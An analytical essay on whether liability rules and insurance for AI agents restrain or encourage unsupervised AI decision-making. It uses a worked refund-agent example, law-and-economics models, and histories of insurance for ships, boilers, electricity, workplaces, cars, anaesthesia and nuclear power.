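# Does pricing and insuring AI risk restrain autonomy or license it?

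## How liability and insurance put a price on AI harm

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Insurance is a contract under which a company takes on an uncertain loss in return for a fixed payment, the premium. Together they let a firm that might hurt someone estimate what the injuries will cost and compare that with what the activity earns. Drivers and surgeons have long worked under this arrangement, which now extends to AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe these agents as systems that take instructions in ordinary language, form plans and act on them with little or no human oversight, for example by placing orders, moving money or changing software.

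People disagree about how putting a price on AI harm affects autonomy, meaning an AI system taking consequential actions without a person approving each one. The price may restrain autonomy because unsupervised mistakes cost money, but it may also license it, because a firm that can insure against its AI system's mistakes has less need for human review, in which a person checks the output before it takes effect.

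### From an error to a damages bill

Suppose a large travel company, invented here to keep the arithmetic simple, has an AI agent that handles 200,000 refund requests a year and issues the refunds itself. Some of the agent's errors cost the company money, such as refunds to customers who were owed nothing. Trout and colleagues count improper refunds among the "bread and butter losses" that AI insurance should handle, and the company has a reason to avoid them even without a law. Other errors cost the customer money. For example, the agent might tell a woman that she can cancel a $5,000 holiday and get a refund, and she might cancel before learning that the terms don't allow one. In a similar case, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline lost in court and had to honour the discount.

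Whether the travel company owes its customer anything depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls negligence the dominant rule; courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. The company could also be liable in other ways under American law. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, point to products liability, which makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product, and to the doctrine that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. They think courts could plausibly extend this doctrine to AI agents.

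The economic model behind all this is short. Let *x* be what the company spends on care for each request, *p(x)* the probability of a harmful error given that spending, and *h* the harm. The best outcome for company and customers taken together is the one that minimises *x + p(x)h*. Suppose the company has these choices:

| Care taken on each request | Cost of care | Chance of harmful error | Expected harm at $5,000 an error | Total |
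|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $0 | 1 in 2,000 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Agent plus automated second check | $0.30 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Agent plus a clerk who reads every decision | $2.00 | 1 in 50,000 | $0.10 | $2.10 |

Under strict liability the company bears the whole of the last column, so it picks the automated check. Under negligence it makes the same choice, provided that the court sets the required care at that point, because with the check in place it owes nothing. (Had nobody invented the automated check, the clerk would be worth her wages.)

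The two rules differ in how often they lead the company to use the agent. The distinction between care level (how much precaution someone takes each time) and activity level (how often they do the thing) goes back to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). Suppose the company could give the agent another batch of small requests, each of which would save 50 cents in staff time. Under strict liability, each request costs the company 80 cents, so it declines. Under negligence, each costs the company 30 cents and customers bear the other 50, so it goes ahead. In general, a firm under strict liability expands until the benefit of one more use equals the cost of care plus expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. Under negligence, it expands until the benefit equals only the cost of care, *x*, which is too far.

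The model may not fully apply to AI because it assumes that injurer and victim are strangers, which a travel company and its customer are not, and that damages equal harm. According to Shavell (2018), courts also restrict strict liability to activities that are uncommon and that remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. He thinks requiring the activity to be uncommon is a logical error. While that requirement stands, though, an AI agent could escape strict liability partly because every firm uses it.

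With the automated check and strict liability, the travel company can expect 20 harmful errors and $100,000 in damages a year, or 50 cents a request, which is an ordinary cost of doing business.

### From a damages bill to a premium

The $100,000 is an average, and some years will be much worse. A big firm may be able to survive those years. Weil and colleagues observe that, for firms too small to do so, insurance makes it possible to take on uncertain AI investments at all.

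In underwriting, an insurer assesses a risk and decides whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price. The customer pays the first part of a loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy's limit. An exclusion is a kind of loss the policy doesn't cover. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the underlying AI model. Insurers can also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, expects early AI policies to rely on two kinds: quota-share reinsurance, in which the reinsurer receives a fixed fraction of the premiums and pays the same fraction of claims, and excess-of-loss reinsurance, which pays once claims pass a threshold.

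Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, put most of these terms into one expression for what an insurer should expect to pay on a single task:

$$L = p\,v\,(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[\min(\max(S-D,\,0),\,C)]$$

Here *p* is the probability of a loss, *S* its size, *D* the deductible and *C* the limit. Any further share of the loss the customer agreed to keep is *ρ*, and *v*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the evidence ties the loss to the agent. If the travel company has a $1,000 deductible on each claim, no further share, perfect evidence and a limit well above $5,000, the insurer expects to pay $4,000 on one request in 10,000. That averages 40 cents a request, or $80,000 a year.

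The insurer will charge more than the expected loss. The difference, called the loading, pays for administration, profit and the capital the insurer holds against bad years. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a coding agent runs a migration on a live customer database, with an expected loss of $6,453 and a premium of $12,324. Most of the difference comes from a charge proportional to the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Assuming a loading of half the expected loss, the travel company's premium is $120,000, or 60 cents a request. Deductibles add 10 cents and the automated check adds 30, so care and risk now cost the company a dollar a request.

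The customer with the cancelled holiday demands her $5,000, and the company notifies its insurer. A claims adjuster asks what the agent told her and whether the policy covers it. Coverage may depend on which policy the company bought. Zhu notes that cyber policies usually require a security breach or something like it, so they may not cover an agent's ordinary mistake. A policy for faulty technology services, or one written for AI errors, fits better. If the claim is valid, the insurer pays $4,000 and the company pays $1,000.

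A limit matters when total losses are large. Suppose the policy pays at most $1 million a year, and a bad software update leads the agent to make the same false promise to 400 customers over a weekend, costing them $2 million in total. After deductibles, the insurer would owe $1.6 million without the limit, but it pays only $1 million, and the company has to pay the other $1 million itself.

The premium also depends on how the company runs its agent. Zhu proposes rating an agent by its permissions, such as whether it can start a payment, and by whether a person must approve its actions first. Shavell shows that if the insurer can observe and price such precautions, a fully insured firm takes as much care as it would without insurance, because every dollar of avoided harm comes off its premium. His model leaves out loading, the amount insurers add to premiums for expenses and profit. When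 the insurer can't observe precautions, cover weakens the incentive to take care. This problem is known as moral hazard, and concern about it led the Soviet Union to ban liability insurance.

### The argument that insurance licenses autonomy

The case for expecting insurance to encourage unsupervised AI rests on five premises.

1. Liability and insurance set prices and do not forbid. Air Canada had to honour a discount, and it remained free to run a chatbot. A firm willing to pay for the harm may carry on causing it.

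2. The price falls as errors fall and data grow. Fewer errors mean a smaller expected loss, and a longer record of claims lets an insurer trim the loading it charged for guesswork. This is a forecast. Trout and colleagues report steady gains in the accuracy of AI systems, yet they judge that insurability is getting worse at present, because capability is growing faster than reliability and the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

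3. Once the price is below the cost of human review, firms drop the review. No saving on a 60-cent premium can pay for a $2 clerk. Xu and colleagues recommend much the same rule: review a task only where the claim that review is expected to prevent exceeds its cost, which they assume to be $45 a task in customer support.

4. The price leaves out rare, concealed, correlated and catastrophic losses. An insurer prices the claims it expects to pay, and harm can go missing on the way to a claim. If half the travel company's wronged customers never learn that the agent misled them, the insurer sees 10 claims a year where there were 20 errors, and the premium drops to $60,000. The customers still lose $100,000. Very rare failures may leave no claims to learn from. A fault in a widely used model can hit thousands of policies together, and Xu and colleagues show that adding more customers does not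 average such a shock away. At the far end, Trout and colleagues regard catastrophes well beyond the low tens of billions of dollars as all but uninsurable by private markets.

5. Total harm can therefore rise while every policy is correctly priced. Let the travel company's error rate halve, to 1 in 20,000, and let the cheaper agent take on four times as many requests. It now makes 40 harmful errors a year instead of 20. The premium per request has fallen, as it should, and no underwriter has made a mistake.

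### The case for the price

People who want the AI insurance market to grow largely agree with sceptics that insurance encourages firms to adopt AI, but they disagree that this is bad. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and colleagues title their opening section "Insurance as the Great Enabler". They cite a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders admitted deliberately slowing AI adoption for fear of errors, and they expect cover to give such firms the confidence to proceed.

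The refund desk example supports their view. Under strict liability, with damages equal to harm, the company weighs the same costs and benefits as society does. The price stops exactly the uses that cost more than they are worth, such as a 50-cent request that costs 80 cents in care and harm. Dropping the clerk is also efficient, because she costs $1.70 more per request than the automated check and prevents only another 40 cents of harm. A rule that kept her would waste $1.30 per request. If total harm grows because people find many more worthwhile uses for a safer machine, the benefits have grown by more than the harm.

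Insurers can also inspect an AI system before it causes harm, whereas courts act only afterwards. An insurer loses money if the system later fails, while an auditor is paid either way. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI agents by trying to break them, repeat the tests every few months, help customers fix the flaws they find, and raise premiums or refuse renewal for customers who do not fix them. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security. Such pressure may direct human attention to where it does the most good. Using 1,000 real records of coding agents, Xu and colleagues estimate that intervening in only 18.8 per cent of tasks would cut the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses by 72 per cent, though the dollar losses come from their own scoring rules because no body of insurance claims yet exists.

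Defenders also have an answer about the missing losses. A careful insurer charges for the bad years it can foresee, and in the market that Xu and colleagues simulated, adding that charge to premiums drove some buyers away, which is a kind of restraint. The firm still bears any loss the insurer excludes. The travel company would owe its 400 customers whatever the policy didn't pay, so as long as it has assets to lose, it has a strong reason to keep a person watching for that mistake.

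## A price on harm compared with a ban

The argument that insurance licenses autonomy rests on the premise that liability and insurance put a price on harm but do not forbid it. This is true of strict liability but only half true of negligence, under which a firm pays for all the harm it causes if it was careless and nothing if it was careful.

### Prices and sanctions

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defined a price as money that someone must pay for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), the magazine *Regulation*'s digest of his article, the cost of a priced activity rises gradually as someone does more of it, whereas the cost of a forbidden activity jumps as soon as someone breaks the law. Cooter classed strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction.

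In the refund desk example, the travel company's best choice was an automated check that costs 30 cents a request and lets through one $5,000 error in 10,000 requests. Suppose a vendor offers a slightly worse check for 25 cents that lets through one error in 8,000, raising expected harm from 50 cents a request to 62.5. Under strict liability, switching would raise the company's total cost per request from 80 cents to 87.5. Under negligence, that cost would jump from 30 cents to 87.5, because the company would fall short of the required care and owe for every error.

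If courts awarded $6,000 an error instead of $5,000, a strictly liable company would pay 90 cents a request and give up any use worth less than that. A company that met the negligence standard would owe nothing at either amount, so it would change its behavior only if the courts changed the standard.

Even if courts tried to keep people in charge by treating human review as the required care, damages that only cover the harm would not make a firm keep a reviewer who costs more than the losses she prevents. In this example, the clerk who reads every decision costs $2.00 a request. A company that drops her, keeps the automated check and pays damages for every error as a negligent firm spends 80 cents a request, so it prefers to be negligent. Shavell notes in a footnote that if courts demand so much care that injurers would rather fall short, the injurers are in effect strictly liable, and the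 sanction becomes a price again. The clerk would be the cheaper option only if damages exceeded $17,000 an error, more than three times the harm.

### One harm under three rules

Suppose the company could give its agent 200,000 ordinary requests a year, each saving $1.50 in staff time, and 100,000 small ones, each saving 50 cents. Every request needs the 30-cent check and causes 50 cents of expected harm. The table leaves out mistakes that staff would make if they handled the requests instead.

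| Rule | Requests the agent handles | Harmful errors | Who bears the harm | Company's gain | Gain after customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 200,000 | 20 | Company pays $100,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Negligence, standard met | 300,000 | 30 | Customers lose $150,000 | $260,000 | $110,000 |
| Ban on the agent | 0 | 0 | Nobody | $0 | $0 |

The agent's error rate is the same in the first two rows, but under negligence the company also has it handle the small requests, so it makes 50% more errors in total. The ban prevents every error but forgoes $140,000 of benefit.

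Shavell proved the general result by comparing what a firm maximises under each rule. Let *a(x, y)* be the firm's benefit from doing something *y* times with care *x*, and let *l(x)* be the expected harm each time. Society does best when *a(x, y) − y l(x)* is as large as possible. A strictly liable firm maximises the same expression. A firm that meets the negligence standard owes nothing for the harm it causes, so the second term disappears. Similarly, a careful driver may take trips he barely values because he would owe nothing to any pedestrians he hit.

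Courts can compensate a little by demanding more care than would otherwise make sense, which makes the activity more expensive. A tax on the activity does this more directly. If the travel company paid a tax of 50 cents on each request while the courts kept using a negligence standard, it would drop the small requests.

All this assumes that the victims are strangers. Shavell found that when they are customers, negligence also leads to the right amount of activity, provided that they know the risk. Diners who know how often restaurants poison people add that risk to the price of the meal and eat out less. If the travel company's customers knew that its agent cost them 50 cents a request, they would pay less for its holidays, and the company would have a reason to restrict the agent, but they probably don't know. Strict liability works even if customers don't know the risk, because the company's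 price already includes it and the company compensates anyone it hurts.

Negligence law puts a price on harm only when a firm has failed to take reasonable care. A firm that meets that standard owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it has little liability to insure against.

### What "licensing" can mean

Licensing an activity can mean making it lawful, making it affordable or making it look acceptable. The case against insurance is much stronger under some of these meanings than others.

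Liability law has already made autonomy lawful, and insurance adds little to that. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) made the legal mechanism precise by distinguishing property rules from liability rules as ways to protect an entitlement, such as the right to clean air or to one's own house. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's agreement if he pays a value that a court or another public body sets. Both rules can protect the same house, since a neighbour must persuade the owner to sell but a government can take the house and pay compensation.

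Only a liability rule protects the customer who cancelled her holiday. Nobody asked whether she would accept a small risk of bad advice from a machine. If the trip was her honeymoon and worth $8,000 to her, she still receives $5,000, even though she would have asked for more. In this sense, liability does license the company to impose the risk without her consent. The alternative, bargaining with every customer over a risk of one in 10,000, would cost more than the risk itself.

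Insurance can make an agent affordable for a small company, but it slightly restrains a large one. Counting its premium, deductibles and automated check, the insured travel company pays a dollar a request, while a strictly liable company that carries the risk itself pays 80 cents. A company that can easily survive a bad year would therefore use its agent less if it had to insure. A small company that a bad year could ruin might not use an agent at all without cover.

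The third meaning is the hardest to test. A firm that has paid its premium may feel that it has also met its moral obligations. The usual evidence that payment can have this effect comes from research on Israeli parents.

### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied 10 private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents were late, a teacher had to wait with the children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child at six randomly chosen centres for parents who were 10 or more minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week the researchers removed the fine without explanation.

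| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled when it began to cost money, and it stayed high when it was free again.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and said that their data could not rule out either. One is that parents learned from the fine how lateness would be punished. The contract had never mentioned lateness, so parents who were often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the place. Once the fine appeared, they had reason to believe that a few shekels were the worst that could happen. The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher as doing them a favour that they shouldn't abuse, but after the fine came to see her as selling a service that they could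 buy as often as they liked. A second experiment gives this explanation some support, because people who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer in an IQ test did worse than people who were told nothing about payment by results.

The information explanation also fits firms fairly well. Many managers hold AI back because they don't know whether a mistake would mean a refund or a scandal. A policy with a $1,000 deductible gives them a figure. If the figure is right, they have no reason to keep worrying. But if the losses from one bad weekend can exceed the policy's limit, they have underestimated their risk, as the parents might have done if the centres had been ready to expel their children.

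Some managers might feel less guilty once they have insurance. But companies routinely compare costs, and insurance can't reduce guilt at a firm that never saw its customers' losses as a moral matter.

The fine was also small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a baby-sitter earned. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

The result may be fragile. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the same situation to people they recruited online and asked how late they expected to be. People expected to be less late when there was a fine, and their moral attitudes did not shift as Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. Survey predictions are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the original study covers only 10 centres in one city. It shows that a small charge can backfire, but gives little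 support to the claim that a premium makes companies reckless.

### When a limit beats a price

Even a well-meant price can let through too much of an activity if the person setting it guesses wrong. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a regulator should name a price or a quantity when it must choose one number in advance and doesn't know exactly what compliance will cost. He measured the advantage of the price by

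$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(B'' + C'')$$

Here *σ²* measures the uncertainty about the cost of a little more safety, and *C″* is how fast that cost rises as safety increases. *B″* is how fast the benefit of a little more safety changes, which is negative because each extra unit helps less than the one before. If this benefit falls faster than the cost rises, *Δ* is negative and a fixed quantity is better. Weitzman's example is a river where slightly more pollution would make it unfit for swimming.

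Suppose many companies' agents send payments through one network, whose staff can correct up to 1,000 mistaken payments a day. If there are more, the network shuts down, at a cost of $5 million. If one payment in 10,000 is mistaken, the network can handle 10 million payments a day. A regulator sets a fee that it expects to hold traffic to 9 million, but the agents prove more useful than it expected, companies send 11 million payments, and the network shuts down. A cap of 9 million would have blocked 2 million of those payments. If each was worth 10 cents to its sender, the cap would have cost senders $200,000 and prevented the $5 million loss.

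The refund desk has no such threshold. Its twentieth error hurts a customer about as much as its first, so a cap would only block useful work.

Weitzman's argument applies more directly to premiums than to damages. An insurer sets a premium in advance, from an estimate, while a court sets damages after the harm has happened. A company that expected to pay for the shutdown would therefore have a reason to stop before causing it. That incentive works only if the company can tell how close everyone else has brought the network to a shutdown, and if it has $5 million to pay.

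Prices do better than a ban when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because those who can reduce harm cheaply then make most of the reductions. The advantage shrinks when costs rise and fall together, as they might among companies that rely on the same few AI models.

Cooter reached a compatible rule, that officials should set a price when they can measure the harm but not the right amount of the activity, and impose a sanction when they know the right amount but can't measure the harm. A cancelled holiday is a good candidate for a price because the receipt shows the loss. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) added practical considerations: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits the travel company well because it knows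 its own agent, can pay $5,000 and has customers with good reason to sue.

### Too low a price, or no sale

Defenders reply that a price equal to the full harm licenses only activity worth its cost. This is true in the table above, where strict liability left the company and its customers better off than either negligence or a ban. A critic who accepts this must argue either that the actual price is too low or that some harms should not be allowed at any price.

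Suppose each of the agent's errors costs a customer $15,000, but courts still award only $5,000. The company bears a cost of 80 cents on each ordinary request, which is worth $1.50, so it keeps using the agent. The true cost is $1.80, so the 200,000 requests leave the company and its customers a combined $60,000 a year worse off. A ban would be better than this price, but so would the right price, which would make the company stop using the agent for these requests even without a ban. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists reasons why firms may take too little care even when they are liable, including too few assets to pay for the harm, competitive pressure, hope of a government bailout, and overconfidence. These are all reasons to correct the incentive, and a ban is only one way to do that.

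The objection to selling is different, because a more accurate price does not answer it. Calabresi and Melamed call an entitlement inalienable when the law forbids its transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Cooter warned that economists who treat law as a list of prices overlook misbehaviour that nobody should be able to buy. Shavell offers a narrower, economic version of the point, since his result for strict liability covers only losses that money can make good. A diner who dies of food poisoning can't collect damages, so diners who underestimate that risk will take too much of it, even when the restaurant must pay.

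Few people would insist that a human decide on refunds, but people might insist that a doctor, rather than an AI system, decide when to withdraw a patient's treatment. Someone who believes this isn't objecting to the hospital's insurance premium, and a lower error rate may not change her mind, so she needs a law that requires a doctor to make the decision.

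## What insurance did for earlier dangerous technologies

A company that could not survive one bad year may stay out of a dangerous business until it can get insurance. Trout and colleagues find such cases throughout the history of technology, and so call insurance "the Great Enabler". In their account, insurers opened ocean trade to small merchants, helped factories and households adapt to steam and electricity, and made nuclear power stations worth building. They also credit insurers with making several of these technologies safer.

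At least 14 of the paper's 37 authors work for insurers or insurance brokers. The paper discloses their employers and notes that not every author endorses every claim, and people who sell insurance can still be right about its history. But the label combines three claims that need separate evidence: that cover expanded the activity, that each use of the technology became less harmful, and that insurers caused the reduction in harm. If cover expanded an activity while the harm fell for other reasons, insurance licensed the activity without restraining it.

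### Ships and boilers

Marine insurance is the easiest case to believe. Suppose a merchant spends £1,000 on a cargo that will sell for £1,200, and one ship in 20 sinks. On average he gains £140, but if everything he owns is aboard, one sinking ruins him. An insurer who covers the full £1,200 expects to pay out £60 and might charge £80. The merchant now makes £120 whether or not the ship arrives. A rich merchant with 20 ships can do without insurance and save, on average, the £20 per voyage that the insurer charges above its expected payout, so it makes sense that Trout and colleagues think smaller ventures benefit most.

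Brandon Nuttall, an executive at Xceedance, which sells services to insurers, goes further and writes that insurance "powered the rise of international trade" in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Trout and his co-authors date modern marine insurance to fourteenth-century Italy, some 300 years earlier. Neither claims that insured ships sank less often or compares insured with uninsured trade. Busy ports attract insurers, so trade may have spurred insurance as much as the reverse.

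Boilers raise a different problem, because an exploding boiler kills people who have no stake in the policy. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer that began business in 1866, sold inspection together with insurance. Mill owners had already used steam for decades, so insurance did not make the technology possible, but it may well have made it safer. An inspector can often see a weak plate long before it fails, and an inspection costs much less than a wrecked mill.

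It is harder to tell how much harm the inspectors prevented. Trout and colleagues mention new hazards and new insurance in their account of steam, but they give no explosion rates. Even a low rate among insured boilers could overstate the inspectors' effect, because careful owners are more likely to invite an inspector and insurers turn away the worst boilers. A fair test would compare similar insured and uninsured boilers over the same years, since steel and safety laws were also improving.

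### Wiring and factory floors

Property insurers dealt with electricity by paying for research. In 1894, worried about fires, they helped to found Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote standards for electrical equipment and tested products against them. Insurers could then look for the laboratory's mark instead of examining every lamp and switch, and shops and wholesalers came to look for it too. No law required the mark, but electrical codes from the National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had also set up, gradually began to require that products such as fire sprinklers be approved by an independent laboratory. Insurance can therefore lead to bans. Here an insurer's condition for cover became a legal requirement, and a builder can't pay more to install an unapproved sprinkler.

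Trout and colleagues cite the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the current when damaged wiring starts to spark, as evidence that the standards save lives. Underwriters Laboratories issued a standard for it in 1996, and the American electrical code required it from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving an electrical failure fell 27 per cent, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, while the number of homes grew. It is unclear how much of this decline is due to the device, because building codes mostly govern new wiring and much else changed in those 23 years. Insurers also no longer fund the laboratory, so the device is better evidence for testing than for insurance.

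Factories had run for generations without workers' compensation, so it can't have enabled industry. Under the compensation laws of the early 1900s, American employers had to pay for injuries at work whoever was at fault, and to insure against the cost. Trout and colleagues, drawing on Mark Aldrich's history *Safety First*, report that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. They credit insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with helping.

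The law changed at the same time as the insurance, so their effects are hard to separate. Even without insurance, the law gave employers a reason to fit guards to their machines. An insurer that checked for guards and charged lower premiums to employers who had them would have kept moral hazard from weakening that reason, but would not have strengthened it.

An insurer improves on the law when its engineers know about safety guards that the employer has never heard of, as must often have been the case in small workshops. But the halving that Trout et al. cite began years after the first laws and continued through the Depression and a world war. They attribute it to better technology as well as better safety practices.

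### Crash tests and closed claims

American insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety after the Second World War. It crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, and manufacturers redesign their cars to score better. Regulators can then raise the legal minimum, after which the institute makes its tests harder. Most of the effect comes from the published information, since a driver might choose a car with a good rating even if it made no difference to his premium.

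Trout and colleagues report that a rollover is 27 per cent less likely to cause serious injury or death in a car from the model years 2010 to 2016 than in one from 1995 to 1999, and they attribute much of this to the institute's ratings. The study behind the figure looked at stronger roofs, side and curtain airbags and other improvements together, so the ratings can explain only part of the reduction. They also cite a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but the institute must account for an even smaller share of that because it did not exist for the first half of the century.

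Car insurance also shows little sign of restraining driving. An ordinary annual premium is the same whether the owner drives 8,000 miles or 9,000, so the extra thousand miles costs nothing more in insurance. Total road deaths depend on how many miles people drive as well as on how safe each mile is.

Anaesthesia is a better case for insurers. After premiums climbed in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, which collects the files of closed malpractice claims and looks for common causes of injury. Insurers were well placed to do this because they had claims from many hospitals. If one patient in 10,000 dies from the anaesthetic, a hospital that performs 5,000 operations a year has about one death every two years, too few to reveal a pattern. The project used its findings to recommend practices, and anaesthetists who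 adopted them paid premiums 15 to 25 per cent lower.

Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Premiums fell as well, even though the average payment on a successful claim rose. Trout and colleagues also note that death and permanent brain damage made up 56 per cent of claims in the 1970s and 32 per cent by the 1990s. The lower share is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks. If 56 of 100 claims are severe and patients then bring 75 more claims for minor injuries, the severe share falls to 32 per cent without anyone being safer.

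The tenfold fall in deaths doesn't have this problem, but we can't credit the project with all of it. The project began only in the mid-1980s, and devices that monitor a patient's oxygen spread through operating theatres at about the same time. Trout and his co-authors say only that people in the field widely regard the project and other efforts by mutual insurers as a major driver, which seems fair. Cheaper cover may have kept some anaesthetists in practice, but it gave few patients a reason to have an operation.

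### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the strongest evidence for the enabling claim. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954 (not 1946, as Trout dates the first licences). According to a draft of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2021 report to Congress, the lack of adequate insurance soon became a significant obstacle. A serious accident was unlikely, but the claims from one could exceed all the available cover, leaving the power company to pay the rest.

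Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The Act required reactor operators to carry private liability insurance, of which insurers could then supply at most $60 million, and committed the federal government to pay the next $500 million. It capped liability for any one accident at that total, $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 money. If a meltdown in 1958 had done $800 million of harm, insurers would have paid $60 million, taxpayers would have paid $500 million, and the victims would have borne the other $240 million unless Congress chose to help them. The operator would have lost its plant but owed its neighbours nothing beyond what its insurers and the government had paid.

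According to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because it wanted to guarantee money for victims and feared that extraordinary liability would thwart nuclear energy. Power companies and equipment suppliers had told the government that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability. Witnesses at later renewals of the Act, including those of 1988 and 2005, supported this claim. They had an obvious interest in doing so, but the NRC believes them.

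If the companies were telling the truth, public money and a cap on liability did more than insurance to enable nuclear power. Private insurers supplied less than 11 per cent of the original $560 million, and the rest was public money. The cap, which the companies also wanted, limited what victims could claim. Trout and colleagues reply that the government's promise gave private insurers the confidence to enter the market and to bear more of the risk than they otherwise would have.

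Insurance was not enough to keep the nuclear power industry growing. Insurers have offered coverage continuously for more than 60 years, but the number of American power reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

### Who would pay today

In 1975 Congress began to move the burden of paying for reactor accidents from taxpayers to the industry. Every operator of a large reactor had to promise to contribute after an accident at any other. The total promised grew with each new large reactor. By November 1982, when the eightieth received its licence, these promises and private insurance together exceeded $560 million, which in effect ended the federal promise to cover large reactors.

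The amounts have grown since. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the pool now contains 95 reactors, and each would owe up to about $158 million, plus up to 5 per cent more if claims exceeded the money available. These payments and the private cover add up to about $16.3 billion, the total given by the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| Who pays for harm outside the plant | 1957 | 2025 |
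|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | $500 million |
| Operators of large reactors, jointly | Nothing | About $15.8 billion |
| Federal government | $500 million | Nothing promised in advance |
| Most that victims can claim | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

Trout and colleagues say the government still pays a third layer on top of these. For large reactors, the official account is different. Congress has committed to considering whether to provide more money if the existing funds run out, and the NRC describes this commitment as neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee. Families near a plant can't buy their own cover for the shortfall, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

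A pool called American Nuclear Insurers sells the private cover and charges an average of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. It inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the pool's judgements tend to agree with the regulator's findings and the industry's own safety index, so the pool seems able to recognise a badly run plant. It is less clear that a surcharge on a $1.1 million premium would do much to improve such a plant.

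The insurers also did well at estimating how often reactors fail, despite having few accidents to learn from. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both estimates with the accident record and found that the insurers' was closer.

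But the insurers had to price only the first part of the loss, and they have not taken on a larger part since. The original $60 million of coverage was worth about $540 million in 2019, when an operator could buy at most $450 million.

The operators' shared layer gives reactor owners a reason to make sure that other owners are careful. Suppose an accident at a site with one reactor does $5.5 billion of off-site harm. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the other $5 billion is split equally among 95 reactors, at about $53 million each. Nearly all of that $5 billion therefore falls on the owners of other reactors. The company that caused the accident pays about 1 per cent of the off-site harm, the same as a company with one reactor and a spotless record. It still has a strong reason to be careful, since it stands to lose its reactor.

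### After Three Mile Island

For several years the operators did little about this. Then, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The NRC says the accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurance adjusters were ready to advance them money for living costs. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, $42 million of it in compensation and the rest in expenses. This was well within the private cover, so neither the other operators nor the government had to contribute.

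Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, almost 14 times as much, and liability insurance does not pay for damage to the policyholder's own property. Trout and colleagues say that the accident made operators recognise how much of this risk was uninsured. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits operators, pools data on incidents and has people from other plants carry out inspections. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), rewards good results with lower premiums. It has unusual leverage because the regulator now requires at least $1.06 billion of cover for damage at each site, and nobody else sells it.

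Serious incidents, such as partial meltdowns, then declined sharply. Trout and his co-authors rely here on Joseph Rees's study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*. The operators were hostages in the sense that an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them. That fear would have given them a reason to inspect one another even without insurance. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much the institute and the mutual achieved by themselves.

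Even if they deserve much of the credit, it is not clear that an ordinary insurance company could repeat their success. The operators were a few dozen companies with similar machines. They owned their insurer, understood the technology better than any outsider and could shame a careless colleague in person. A commercial insurer with thousands of customers in different trades has none of these advantages, and it may lose a customer to a rival if it asks too many questions.

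### A subsidy or a bargain

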